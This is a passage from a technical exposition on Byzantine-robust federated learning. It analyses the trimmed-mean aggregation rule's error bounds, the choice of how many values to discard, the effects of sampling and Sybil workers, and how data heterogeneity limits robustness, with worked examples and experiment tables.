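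The α/√m term comes from the same kind of argument as Huber's result on the median, in which two different true distributions can produce identical reports. Suppose the workers' averages follow one of two normal distributions, both with standard deviation σ, whose means are about 2.5ασ apart. For small α, the two curves overlap except for a share of about α, which the Byzantine workers can supply in either case. The server cannot tell the two cases apart, so it gives the same answer in both and is wrong by at least 1.25ασ in one of them. Since σ is a constant divided by √m, this error is proportional to α/√m. For small α, 1.25ασ is also the worst-case bias of the median on normal data.

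The upper and lower bounds agree on how the error depends on α, n and m, apart from logarithms, which is what people mean when they call the trimmed mean "order-optimal". But the upper bound has a factor of d in front of both terms, while the lower bound has none on the first and √d on the second. For a model with a million parameters, the first terms differ by a factor of a million and the second by a thousand, before counting logarithms and 1/ε. These gaps are too large for anyone to use the theorem to predict the error of such a model, but it is useful for knowing which changes to the system would reduce the error.

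### How tails set the size of the bias

The α/√m rate depends on the assumption about tails. When all the adversaries report high values, the server trims roughly a fraction α of the honest values from the low end, which shifts the estimate upward by about α times the trimmed values' distance from the mean.

If the only assumption is a finite variance σ², a group making up a fraction α of the values can be about σ/√α from the mean, since anything farther would make the variance larger than σ². The shift is then α·σ/√α, or √α·σ. If the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution (sub-Gaussian), the group can be only about √(log(1/α)) standard deviations away, and the shift is of order α√(log(1/α))·σ.

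Oliveira and colleagues cover the cases in between and beyond. Let ν_p be the p-th root of the expected value of |X − μ|ᵖ, so that ν₂ is the ordinary standard deviation. They prove that the part of the trimmed mean's error due to false values is at most a constant times

$$\nu_p\,\alpha^{1-1/p}$$

for whichever p ≥ 1 makes this smallest. The result holds even if the variance is infinite, and no rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The next table gives the rates without their constants, each as a multiple of the relevant ν_p or σ.

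| What is known about honest values | Rate | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite ν₁.₅, variance perhaps infinite | α^(1/3) | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Finite variance | α^(1/2) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Finite fourth moment | α^(3/4) | 0.18 | 0.032 | 0.0056 |
| Sub-Gaussian | α√log(1/α) | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.0026 |
| Exactly normal (best rule) | α | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

Light tails matter most when there are few attackers. The rows differ by a factor of 100 when one worker in a thousand is Byzantine, but by a factor of less than five when a tenth are.

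In distributed training, each worker reports an average gradient over m data points. If the gradients on single data points have finite variance, the distribution of this average gets closer to normal as m grows. So a system with plenty of data per worker can be near the bottom of the table even if the gradients on single data points have heavy tails. The upper rows are more relevant when workers use small batches.

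Oliveira and colleagues analyse the ordinary trimmed mean, but they trim slightly more values than the number of false ones requires, to allow for extreme values from honest workers. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, they set b to f plus log(4/δ), rounded up. With 1,000 workers, 100 of them Byzantine, and δ = 1%, b is 106.

Lugosi and Mendelson prove the finite-variance and sub-Gaussian rates for a variant of the trimmed mean. Their rule uses half of the values to set cut-off points, then moves extreme values in the other half to those points instead of discarding them. The fraction cut at each end must be more than eight times the contaminated fraction α, which is impossible once α reaches 1/16. Their theorem gives the right dependence on α, but the rule in this form cannot handle the running example, where 20% of workers are Byzantine.

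On exactly normal data, the trimmed mean is worse than the best rate by a factor of order √(log(1/α)), which grows very slowly as α shrinks. Its worst-case bias is about twice the median's when 1% of workers are Byzantine, and 3.2 times the median's when 0.01% are. Lugosi and Mendelson call improvement here "possible" but "slight", and note that for some sub-Gaussian distributions no rule can beat α√(log(1/α)). The median does better on normal data because the distribution is symmetric, which the trimmed mean's guarantee does not require.

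### Guarantees without a probability distribution

All of these results assume random data. Allouah and colleagues use a definition that does not. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\,\sigma_S^2,$$

where x̄_S is the average over S and σ_S² is the variance over S, the mean squared distance of its vectors from that average. The set S stands for the honest workers. Since the server does not know who they are, the inequality has to hold for every possible choice of S. The error is now the distance from the honest average, not from the true mean.

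They then use κ to bound the gradient at the end of training, assuming that the variance of the honest gradients is at most G² at every w and that the server returns the model from the round with the smallest aggregated gradient. At that model, the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. As before, running more rounds does not reduce the first term.

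For the trimmed mean with b = f, they prove κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)). As shown earlier, the exact value is f/(n − 2f), the smallest possible for any rule. The table compares the two values. Their square roots, in brackets, bound the error in units of the honest standard deviation.

| α | Published κ | Direct bound, equal to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 (0.92σ) | 0.125 (0.35σ) |
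| 0.2 | 2.67 (1.63σ) | 0.33 (0.58σ) |
| 0.3 | 7.88 (2.81σ) | 0.75 (0.87σ) |
| 0.4 | 36 (6.00σ) | 2 (1.41σ) |

The published value is too large by a factor of 6(1 − α)/(1 − 2α), which grows without bound as α approaches one half. The 6 comes from two steps in the proof. The server may keep up to f false values and discard up to 2f honest ones, and the proof first treats all 3f values as if they pushed the result in the same direction. It then bounds the contribution of the surviving false values by that of the discarded honest ones, which doubles the total.

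Xiang and colleagues later gave the same coefficient with the same proof. A tighter one would change little in their results, because they only need κ to be proportional to f/n, and it is when α is bounded away from one half. Their explicit bound for non-convex losses also contains the term 23,625κG², so a κ eight times smaller would still leave a very large constant. The smaller value matters more for estimating the actual error from κ.

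Even the exact κ gives a loose error bound for well-behaved data, because the bound uses only the variance and so cannot improve on the √α row of the earlier table. With 1% Byzantine workers, the minimum κ gives a bound of 0.10σ, while the error is 0.027σ when the honest values are normally distributed.

### The price of many coordinates

A bias that is small in every coordinate can add up to a large one for the whole vector. If the server is off by c in each of d coordinates, the length of the error is

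$$\sqrt{c^2+c^2+\dots+c^2}=c\sqrt d.$$

Suppose a model has a million parameters, 20% of the workers are Byzantine, and the noise is independent and normal with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A bias of 0.42σ per coordinate then produces an error vector of length 420σ.

The (f, κ) definition has no factor of √d because the honest variance, like the squared error, is a sum over the coordinates.

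The penalty is relative to the best rules. Lugosi and Mendelson construct a rule for vectors in which the false values contribute an error of at most order √(α·V), where V is the largest variance of the honest vectors in any one direction. With independent coordinates, V is σ², so this error does not depend on d. The corresponding error for the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the total variance, so it is larger by a factor of √(total variance / V). This factor is √d if the noise is equally strong in every direction, and much less if most of the noise is in a few directions.

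A rule that examines whole vectors can do better because it can detect errors that are small in each coordinate but large in combination. Suppose each false report is 3σ too high in each of the d coordinates. Honest values occasionally lie that far out, so no single coordinate looks unusual. But along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates rise together, the false report is 3σ√d from the honest average, or 3,000σ for a million parameters, while honest reports vary by only σ. The trimmed mean cannot use this difference because it sorts each coordinate separately.

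With few workers, however, the disadvantage is much smaller than √d. If the example with a million parameters has 100 workers, the average of the 80 honest ones would itself have a random error of about 112σ, and no rule can get far below that. The trimmed mean's error of 420σ is then about four times as large, rather than a thousand times. The full factor appears only when workers greatly outnumber parameters. The better rules also have drawbacks. Lugosi and Mendelson's takes time exponential in d to compute, and a faster method that they cite, by Diakonikolas and others, needs at least on the order of (d/α) log d samples, which here means workers.

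The bound in Yin and colleagues' theorem depends on d for two reasons. Adding up the coordinates contributes one factor of √d, which is a real weakness of the trimmed mean. The other factor comes from the grid and may only be an artifact of the proof. It is unnecessary in the mean-estimation example, because the honest gradients differ by the same amounts at every w.

Both factors shrink if most parameters of the ideal model are zero. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, study linear models in which at most k of the d parameters matter. One machine combines the trimmed mean of the gradients with its own data, and adds a penalty that pulls small parameters to exactly zero. They set the penalty at about the size of the error to be expected in a single coordinate, so in the irrelevant coordinates it can absorb the bias instead of letting it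 accumulate. After enough rounds, the distance from the true parameters is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{nm}}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{m}}.$$

With d = 10,000 and k = 10, the factor √(k log d) is about 9.6, compared with 100 for √d. The theorem requires a starting model that is already fairly accurate. The remaining error shrinks only if k log d is smaller than √m, so this example needs more than roughly 8,500 data points per worker, ignoring constants.

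## How many values must be discarded?

The guarantees so far assume that b is at least f, but the server has to choose b without knowing f. The error is unbounded if b is too low, but a larger b than necessary makes the server discard honest values it could have used. How much accuracy this loses depends on how those values are distributed.

### Discarding too few

With b = 1 in the running example, the server discards the honest 1 and one of the two reports of 100. It averages 2 through 8 and the other 100, and gets 16.9 instead of the honest mean of 4.5. The remaining false value has a weight of one eighth in the average, so the Byzantine workers can make the result as high as they like. If both report 7,965, the aggregate is exactly 1,000.

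If b < f and all f Byzantine workers send values above the honest ones, f − b false values remain after trimming, each with weight 1/(n − 2b). Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, show how this affects the guarantees with a simple case in which all honest workers report 0 and all Byzantine workers report 1. The trimmed mean is then (f − b)/(n − 2b) instead of 0. Since the honest variance is zero, no multiple of it can bound the error, so no robustness coefficient κ exists.

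They also prove that training can diverge. For every b below f, there is an aggregation rule that tolerates b Byzantine workers, and a set of well-behaved loss functions, for which the loss grows without limit at any fixed step size. The trimmed mean can also fail this way. Suppose all eight honest workers have the loss λ(w − w\*)²/2 and therefore report the same gradient g, while the two Byzantine workers report −15g. With b = 1, the server averages seven copies of g and one of −15g, which gives −g, so it steps away from the minimum. With ηλ = 0.5, the distance from w\* grows by half in every round and reaches 58 times its initial value after ten rounds.

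A milder attack does less damage. Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, simulated 20 banks or hospitals training a classifier on synthetic records for 60 rounds. The Byzantine workers reversed and doubled their updates, and their share ranged from 0 to 35%. The server trimmed 30% of the values at each end (b = 6). When the Byzantine share was below about 20%, both the trimmed mean and the plain average stayed close to the 84% accuracy reached without an attack. At 35%, accuracy with the plain average had fallen to 32%. Accuracy with the trimmed mean fell more slowly until the Byzantine share neared 30%, where trimming stopped protecting the model.

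A simple example shows why the plain average did so much worse. Suppose 13 of the 20 workers are honest and send the same vector u, while the seven Byzantine workers each send −2u. The plain average is (13u − 14u)/20 = −0.05u, which points slightly backwards. The trimmed mean keeps seven honest updates and one false one, which is too small to reverse the step, so the result is (7u − 2u)/8 = 0.625u.

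The attack also hurt performance when b was large enough. With five Byzantine workers, the trimmed mean reached 76.7% accuracy. Its F1 score on the rarer class, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.39, compared with 0.72 for plain averaging without an attack. Trimming had reduced accuracy only slightly at low Byzantine shares, so the attack probably caused most of this loss.

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, tested a stronger version of the same attack. Four workers, each representing an airline, had simulated sensor records from 50 engines each and jointly trained a model to predict how many cycles an engine had left before failure. The trimming fraction was 0.25, so b = 1. Attackers computed an honest update and multiplied it by −10. The figures below are root-mean-square prediction errors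 in cycles, taken from the best of 50 rounds and averaged over five runs.

| Workers | Attackers | Plain average | Trimmed mean, b = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 84.0 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 |

With two attackers among four workers, trimming did not help. If the honest updates are all u, the server keeps one honest and one false update, and their average is −4.5u, the same as the plain average of all four. No other choice of b would have helped, because b must be below n/2, which is 2 here.

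With six workers, two of them attackers, the server still discarded only one value at each end, because a quarter of six rounds down to one. Discarding two at each end (b = 2), which for six values is the same as taking the median, cut the error from 84.0 to 37.3 and did no noticeable harm when there was no attack.

### Discarding too many

When b is above f, every surviving value lies within the honest range, but the worst-case error is larger than it needs to be. Chen and colleagues prove that any rule able to tolerate b Byzantine workers has

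$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{b}{n-f-b}$$

when only f of them are present. The proof reuses the earlier example of zeros and ones, with b ones instead of f. The rule must return 0, because all the ones could be false. If f of the zeros are false instead, the honest average is b/(n − f), and the bound follows as before.

The trimmed mean attains this bound. Under a full upward push, the server discards the b lowest honest values and the b − f highest. Restoring those high values could only raise the result, so the shift is no larger than if the server had cut b honest values from the bottom and none from the top. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for b = f then applies with b values cut instead of f, and limits the squared shift to b/(n − f − b) times the honest variance. In the running example, κ is 0.33 with b = 2, 0.6 with b = 3 and 1 with b = 4.

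Published coefficients for the trimmed mean are larger than this. Chen and colleagues prove their matching upper bound for a different rule, which replaces each report with the average of its n − b nearest neighbours and then applies Krum to the results. That rule's coefficient is at most 84b/(n − f − b), which has the right form but a large constant.

Setting f = 0 in the lower bound gives b/(n − b), the error introduced by guarding against attackers when there are none. Yang, Shi and Li had already studied this case in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (2025) and found that a rule's worst-case error without Byzantine workers grows with the number of Byzantine workers it can tolerate.

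The excess error carries over to the finished model. Chen and colleagues construct losses for which the average squared gradient stays at or above bG²/(n − f − b) however long training runs, unless the model never moves from its starting point. Here G² is, as before, the limit on the honest gradients' variance. In their example the Byzantine workers follow the protocol. Scaled to ten workers with f = 2 and b = 3, the example has three honest workers whose losses are lowest at w = −1, while the other seven workers' losses are lowest at 0. The best model for the eight honest workers is at −3/8. A server that trims three values at each end always discards the gradients from the three workers whose losses are lowest at −1, so the model settles at 0.

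Other error bounds also grow with b. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) bounds the trimmed mean's error by a sum that includes 3b/(n − 2b) times the largest honest deviation. With 100 workers, that factor is 0.375 for b = 10 and 6 for b = 40, even if only five workers are Byzantine.

### Why more trimming can still reduce the bias

For normally distributed honest values, setting b above f reduces the worst-case bias, even though these bounds suggest keeping b as close to f as possible. When adversaries push the mean upward, the server cuts honest values only from the bottom if b = f, but a larger b also cuts some from the top, which partly restores the balance.

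With many workers and a trimming fraction β, the server removes a share β/(1 − α) of the honest values from the bottom and (β − α)/(1 − α) from the top. If z₁ and z₂ are the lower and upper cut-off points in standard deviations, the shift is

$$\frac{\varphi(z_1)-\varphi(z_2)}{1-\frac{2\beta-\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\;\sigma .$$

For α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the two shares are 0.222 and 0.111, the densities are 0.298 and 0.189, and the shift is 0.16σ, down from 0.21σ with β = 0.1.

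The next table keeps α at 0.1 and adds honest values from a skewed distribution, the exponential, which has a long upper tail. Here adversaries do the most harm by pushing downward, because that makes the server discard more of the upper tail.

| Trimming fraction β | Normal data | Exponential data | Worst honest data | Extra random error, normal data, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21σ | 0.27σ | 0.35σ | 3% |
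| 0.2 | 0.16σ | 0.34σ | 0.53σ | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.15σ | 0.38σ | 0.71σ | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0.14σ | 0.41σ | 0.89σ | 18% |

There is no conflict, because κ describes worst-case honest data, which are as lopsided as possible, and symmetric data are far from that. With exponential data, trimming makes the result too low even without an attack, by 0.17σ at β = 0.1 and 0.24σ at β = 0.2, because the values cut from the long tail lie farther from the mean than those cut from the other end.

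The last column compares the trimmed mean's random error with that of a plain average. Trimming usually increases the error only slightly. With 100 workers and normal data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increases it from about 0.103σ to 0.107σ, while the worst-case bias falls by 0.05σ.

Trimming many values adds little error when the workers have similar data, and enough of it to make their reports close to normally distributed, but it adds more when batches are small and the data are skewed.

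### The two mistakes compared

Chen and colleagues also tested both mistakes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They divided the 50,000 training images equally among 16 workers and trained a neural network with the trimmed mean, trying every b from 0 to 7. Either none or four of the workers were Byzantine, and the Byzantine workers sent random noise. The mix of classes was similar across workers in some runs and varied greatly in others. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 10.

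| b | f = 0, similar mixes | f = 0, very different mixes | f = 4, similar mixes | f = 4, very different mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 77.7 | 47.3 | 75.8 | 49.8 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

With similar mixes and four Byzantine workers, setting b three too high lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while setting it one too low lowered accuracy by 50. Training failed in the second case even though random noise is a weak attack. If the honest values are small compared with the noise, all four false values fall on the same side of them in only about one coordinate in eight. In the other seven, trimming three values at each end removes every false one.

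Overshooting was expensive only when the workers had very different data. There, going from b = 0 to b = 7 with no attackers present cost 22 points. (The next section explains why.)

A server with no good estimate of f could assume the largest number of Byzantine workers that its aggregation rule can withstand, as *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (a 2026 paper on two other robust rules) suggests. For the trimmed mean, that amounts to using the median (the b = 7 row in the table).

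### Fake identities

An estimate of f is hard to defend when anyone can join, because one attacker can take part under many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, note that an adversary can create fake clients or take over real devices. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) calls federated learning inherently susceptible to these attacks when participants can come and go freely. That survey describes an early attack in which two fake workers were enough to make a model classify handwritten 1s as 7s.

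*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) attributes the threat from fake workers to all workers having equal influence, which lets an attacker with enough fake workers outweigh any number of honest ones. Against a trimmed mean, the attacker can need fewer fake workers than there are honest ones. If there are h honest workers and the server trims a fraction β at each end, slightly more than βh/(1 − β) fake workers are enough for an extreme value to survive trimming. With 1,000 honest workers and β = 0.2, the attacker needs 251. The server can raise β, but no β below one half prevents this once there are as many fake workers as honest ones.

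*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this limit in a simulated health-records system. Plain averaging was already failing when a third of the workers were fake, with an average AUC of 0.57 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Three robust rules held up while fake workers were a minority, but all three failed when fake workers made up 50% or 60% of the total.

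### Random sampling

Even when the total number of Byzantine workers is known, the number that will report in a given round may not be. Large federated systems usually request updates from only a random sample of workers each round, and by chance some samples contain too many Byzantine workers.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 workers are Byzantine and the server samples 20 per round. On average, two of the 20 are Byzantine. Setting b = 4 allows for twice that number, but about 4% of samples contain more than four. The chance of at least one such round passes one half by round 17 and reaches almost 99% by round 100. If a round has five Byzantine workers and all five push in the same direction, one false value survives trimming in each coordinate, with a weight of one twelfth. A large enough value can ruin the model in a single step.

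If 10% of all workers are Byzantine and the server samples 20 workers per round, it needs to discard the b = 9 largest and 9 smallest values to have a 99% chance of never sampling more than b Byzantine workers in 500 rounds. Only two values remain, and their average is the median. The Byzantine fraction varies less in larger samples, so if the server samples 100 workers, b = 23 is enough and it can average 54 values.

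Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a general condition. Let s be the number of workers sampled per round, T the number of rounds and P the desired probability that no round contains more than b Byzantine workers. If b/s is between α and one half, it is enough that

$$s \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\bigl(T/(1-P)\bigr)}{D(b/s,\;\alpha)}, \qquad D(x,\alpha)=x\ln\frac{x}{\alpha}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-\alpha}.$$

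D measures how far the tolerated share b/s is from the true share α. The closer the two shares are, the larger the sample has to be. Sampling every worker also works, since the share in the sample is then exactly α.

Under this condition, no b is guaranteed to work if the sample is smaller than a certain minimum. For a Byzantine share of α = 0.1, T = 500 rounds and P = 0.99, the minimum is 26. It does not depend on the total number of workers, and it depends on the number of rounds only through a logarithm, so tripling T to 1,500 raises it only to 29. Doubling α to 0.2 has a much larger effect, raising the minimum at 500 rounds to 57.

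These figures are somewhat cautious. Allouah and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters for 500 rounds with 150 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, and varied how many workers the server sampled. They set b to half the sample, rounded down, and averaged each report with its nearest neighbours before trimming. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers.

Above the minimum, a larger sample lets the server bring b/s closer to α, which lowers the bound on the final error. This benefit levels off. With 1,000 workers, 20% of them Byzantine, and the same 500 rounds, sampling about 190 workers per round already gives an error of the best possible order. In ordinary federated averaging without attackers, by contrast, each added worker keeps reducing the random error.

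## What happens when honest workers disagree?

Suppose ten honest workers report on one coordinate. Eight report 0 and two report 10, so the average is 2. A server with b = 2 discards both 10s and two of the zeros, then averages the remaining six zeros and gets 0. The error is half the honest spread σ, which is more than the 0.44σ that two Byzantine workers caused in the running example.

Let ȳ be the average of all n reports, L the average of the b lowest and U the average of the b highest. With no Byzantine workers,

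$$\mathrm{TM}_b-\bar y \;=\; \frac{b}{n-2b}\Bigl[(\bar y-L)-(U-\bar y)\Bigr].$$

The bracket is the low tail's distance from the average minus the high tail's. Here the low tail is 2 below the average and the high tail is 8 above, so the error is 2/6 × (2 − 8) = −2. If one of the two unusual workers had reported −10 instead, the tails would balance and the error would be zero. The bias comes from skewness and always points away from the longer tail. The squared error in this example, 4, is a quarter of the variance, 16, which is the largest ratio allowed by the limit b/(n − b) from the previous section.

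"Bias" in this section means the gap between the aggregated value and the honest workers' average. When workers draw their data from different distributions, there may be no single true mean to compare with.

### Whose values the server discards

Reports become skewed when a few workers hold data that the others lack. Suppose ten workers train a model to recognise handwritten digits, and each worker has images of only one digit. The model is softmax regression, which scores each digit by a weighted sum of the pixels and converts the scores into probabilities. Let p be the probability the model gives a digit for one image. The gradient for the weight between a pixel and that digit is the pixel's brightness times (p − 1) if the image shows that digit, and times p otherwise.

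Suppose a pixel has brightness 1 in every 7 and is dark in all other digits. At the start, the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. For the weight between this pixel and the digit 7, the worker with the 7s reports a gradient of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The other nine report 0, because the pixel is dark in all their images. The average is −0.09, so a server that averages will raise the weight. A server that trims one value at each end discards the −0.9 and gets 0. The other nine workers will report 0 in every later round, so the weight never moves, and the model never learns that this pixel indicates a 7.

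Real images overlap more than this, so the loss is rarely total, but it can still be large. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Chen and colleagues, needless trimming lowered accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on the most uneven data, where a typical class was concentrated in about three of the 16 workers. Trimming one value at each end reduced accuracy by 3.3 points, and trimming a second reduced it by another 9.3. When the class mixes were only moderately uneven, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 75.0% as b rose from 0 to 7.

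High overall accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one class. If 7s make up a tenth of the test images, a model that recognises every digit except 7 still scores 90%.

### More data per worker removes only part of the disagreement

Honest values differ for two reasons. One is sampling noise, which arises because each worker has a limited sample, and the other is heterogeneity, which arises because the samples come from different distributions. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* separates the two by writing the value of honest worker k as

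$$x_k=\theta+d_k+\xi_k,$$

where θ is the common target, d_k is a fixed offset for that worker and ξ_k is noise. Suppose no offset is larger than D, no noise term is larger than U, and the average noise of the honest workers is at most V. If b is at least f, the trimmed mean is then within

$$\frac{n-f}{n-2b}(D+V)+\frac{3b}{n-2b}(D+U)$$

of θ. As each worker collects more data, U and V shrink towards zero but D stays where it is. With 20 workers and b = f = 4, the bound falls to 2.33D and no further.

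In the earlier example of estimating a mean, with 20% Byzantine workers and identically distributed data, the final error was 0.42 with 100 data points per worker and 0.042 with 10,000. If the workers' own true means also vary, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the variance among honest workers' estimates becomes 1 + 100/m, where m is the number of data points per worker. The errors become 0.59 and 0.42. Using a hundred times as much data now reduces the error by less than 30%, compared with 90% when the data were identically distributed.

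Other ways of reducing noise have the same limit. For example, workers can report a running average of their gradients over many rounds. This smooths out the randomness of small batches, but it doesn't remove the differences between workers' data, because a worker that has only 7s has only 7s in every round.

### The error floor

Most theorems measure heterogeneity by G², the limit on the honest gradients' variance used earlier. In symbols,

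$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2\le G^2.$$

H is the set of honest workers, F_i is the loss on worker i's data, and F_H is the average of the honest losses. G is an upper bound on the root-mean-square distance between the honest workers' gradients ∇F_i and their average ∇F_H. An aggregation rule with robustness coefficient κ returns a vector within √κ·G of ∇F_H. When ∇F_H is shorter than √κ·G, the aggregate may be zero or point the wrong way, and training can stall.

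This puts a floor of order κG² under the squared gradient. Allouah and colleagues proved a floor of 4κG² in *Fixing by Mixing*. The same group lowered it to κG² for the average over all rounds in *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023). The constant is larger for more complicated training. Chen and colleagues have 90κG² when workers take several steps on their own data between reports.

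Is the floor real, or just a weakness of the proofs? Chen and colleagues settle this with an example that needs no false reports at all. The previous section used it with b set too high, but it works just as well when b is exactly right. Take n = 10 and b = f = 2, and a model with one parameter:

- Two honest workers have the loss cG(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1.
- Six honest workers have the loss cGw², which is lowest at 0.
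- The two Byzantine workers also have the loss cGw², and they compute and report its gradient correctly.

Setting c = 2/√3 makes the honest variance exactly G². In every round, two workers report 2cG(w + 1) and eight report 2cGw. The server discards the two larger values and two of the smaller ones, then averages the rest to get 2cGw, so with a suitable step size the model settles at 0. The average honest gradient is 2cG(w + ¼), so the best model for the honest workers is at −¼. At w = 0 the squared honest gradient is G²/3. With these numbers κ is also 1/3, so the trimmed mean's error is exactly at the floor.

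Changing the step size does not help, because too large a step only makes the model oscillate or diverge.

Plain averaging would have done much better here, settling at −0.2, where the squared honest gradient is 25 times smaller, at G²/75. But it would have offered no protection if the two Byzantine workers had sent something worse.

### Why an unusual honest worker looks like a liar

In this example, the server sees eight workers that agree with each other and two that do not. There are two explanations it cannot rule out:

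| Who is Byzantine | Best model for the honest workers |
|---|---|
| The two workers with the lowest loss at −1 | 0 |
| Two of the eight workers with the lowest loss at 0 | −0.25 |

The reports are identical in both cases in every round, so neither a longer history nor a better statistical test would distinguish the two. The server can detect that two workers are unusual, but to determine why, it would need other information, such as trustworthy data of its own.

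It could hedge by returning −0.125, which gives a squared gradient of G²/12 in either case. *Robust Distributed Learning* contains a lower bound for all distributed algorithms,

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2,$$

and with these numbers it is also G²/12, so hedging is the best any algorithm can do here. But a rule with a finite κ is not free to hedge. As in the earlier example of zeros and ones, it has to return the majority's shared gradient exactly, in case the two workers at −1 are the liars. The price of being exactly right in that case is a squared gradient four times larger than necessary in the other.

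### Disagreement lowers the tolerable Byzantine fraction

For many ordinary models, no finite G makes the bound G² hold. Allouah and colleagues give an example from least-squares regression with two honest workers, each holding one data point. At parameter w, one worker's gradient is w and the other's is 0, so their variance is w²/4, which grows without limit as w moves away from zero.

They therefore allow the variance to grow with the honest gradient itself:

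$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2.$$

The two-worker example satisfies this with G = 0 and B = 1. Under this weaker assumption, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the error unless

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The limit is the familiar one half when B = 0, and it falls to a third when B² = 1, a quarter when B² = 2 and a tenth when B² = 8.

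A large group of workers with nearly flat losses can cause this. Suppose three workers have the loss (w − 10)²/2, three have w²/2, and the other four have 0.005w². The four have so little curvature that they hardly affect which model is best. If the three workers at 0 are Byzantine, the best honest model is at 9.87, and if the three workers at 10 are Byzantine, it is at 0. The Byzantine workers are only 30% of the total, but they are half of the six workers that largely determine the best model. When w is between 0 and 10, a trimmed mean with b = 3 discards the gradients from both groups of three, so it uses only the four flat losses and drifts slowly towards 0. In the general proof, the flat losses become flatter and the two minima move farther apart. Once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), both changes can continue without limit while the assumption still holds.

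Allouah and colleagues prove that training with any rule of coefficient κ converges to within a bounded error if κB² < 1. They knew of no rule whose κ was small enough to reach the limit 1/(2 + B²). The trimmed mean with b = f reaches it, because its exact coefficient is f/(n − 2f), as derived earlier. For B² = 1, the published coefficient guarantees convergence only up to about 11% Byzantine workers, compared with 33% for the exact value.

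Heterogeneity may also slow training. For losses with suitable curvature, the proven convergence rate includes the factor 1 − κB². With 20% Byzantine workers and B² = 1, this factor is two thirds, so the guarantee requires 1.5 times as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues observed some slowing in practice, but it is an open question whether it is unavoidable.

They also tested for the breakdown experimentally. Ten honest workers, each with images of only one handwritten digit, trained a logistic regression model alongside one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed the sign of their gradients. The server mixed similar reports together, then applied the trimmed mean or one of three other robust rules. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, which here means four or more Byzantine workers. A limit of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2.

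More recent results show the same effect without mixing. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, 20 workers trained a neural network on handwritten digits. The experimenters distributed part of the data at random. They sorted the rest by digit and dealt it out in order, so each worker's share of it covered only a few digits. The Byzantine workers used bit-flipping, which reverses the sign of the gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

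| Share of data sorted by digit | Byzantine workers | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 20 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| 50% | 6 of 20 | 82.7 | 91.1 |
| 50% | 7 of 20 | 31.7 | 83.6 |
| 60% | 6 of 20 | 33.6 | 75.7 |
| 70% | 6 of 20 | 10.3 | 36.0 |

With six Byzantine workers, training with the trimmed mean produced a usable model when 50% of the data was sorted, but one no better than guessing when 70% was sorted. Adding a seventh Byzantine worker harmed the model about as much as sorting another 10% of the data. The figures of 31.7, 33.6 and 36.0 are averages over runs that varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 to 24 points, as one might expect near the point where the method fails.

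The median did better in every row, although its κ, a worst-case measure, is worse. The type of attack also mattered a great deal. With 70% of the data sorted and six Byzantine workers sending random noise, the trimmed mean still reached 93.0%.

### False labels: a case for plain averaging

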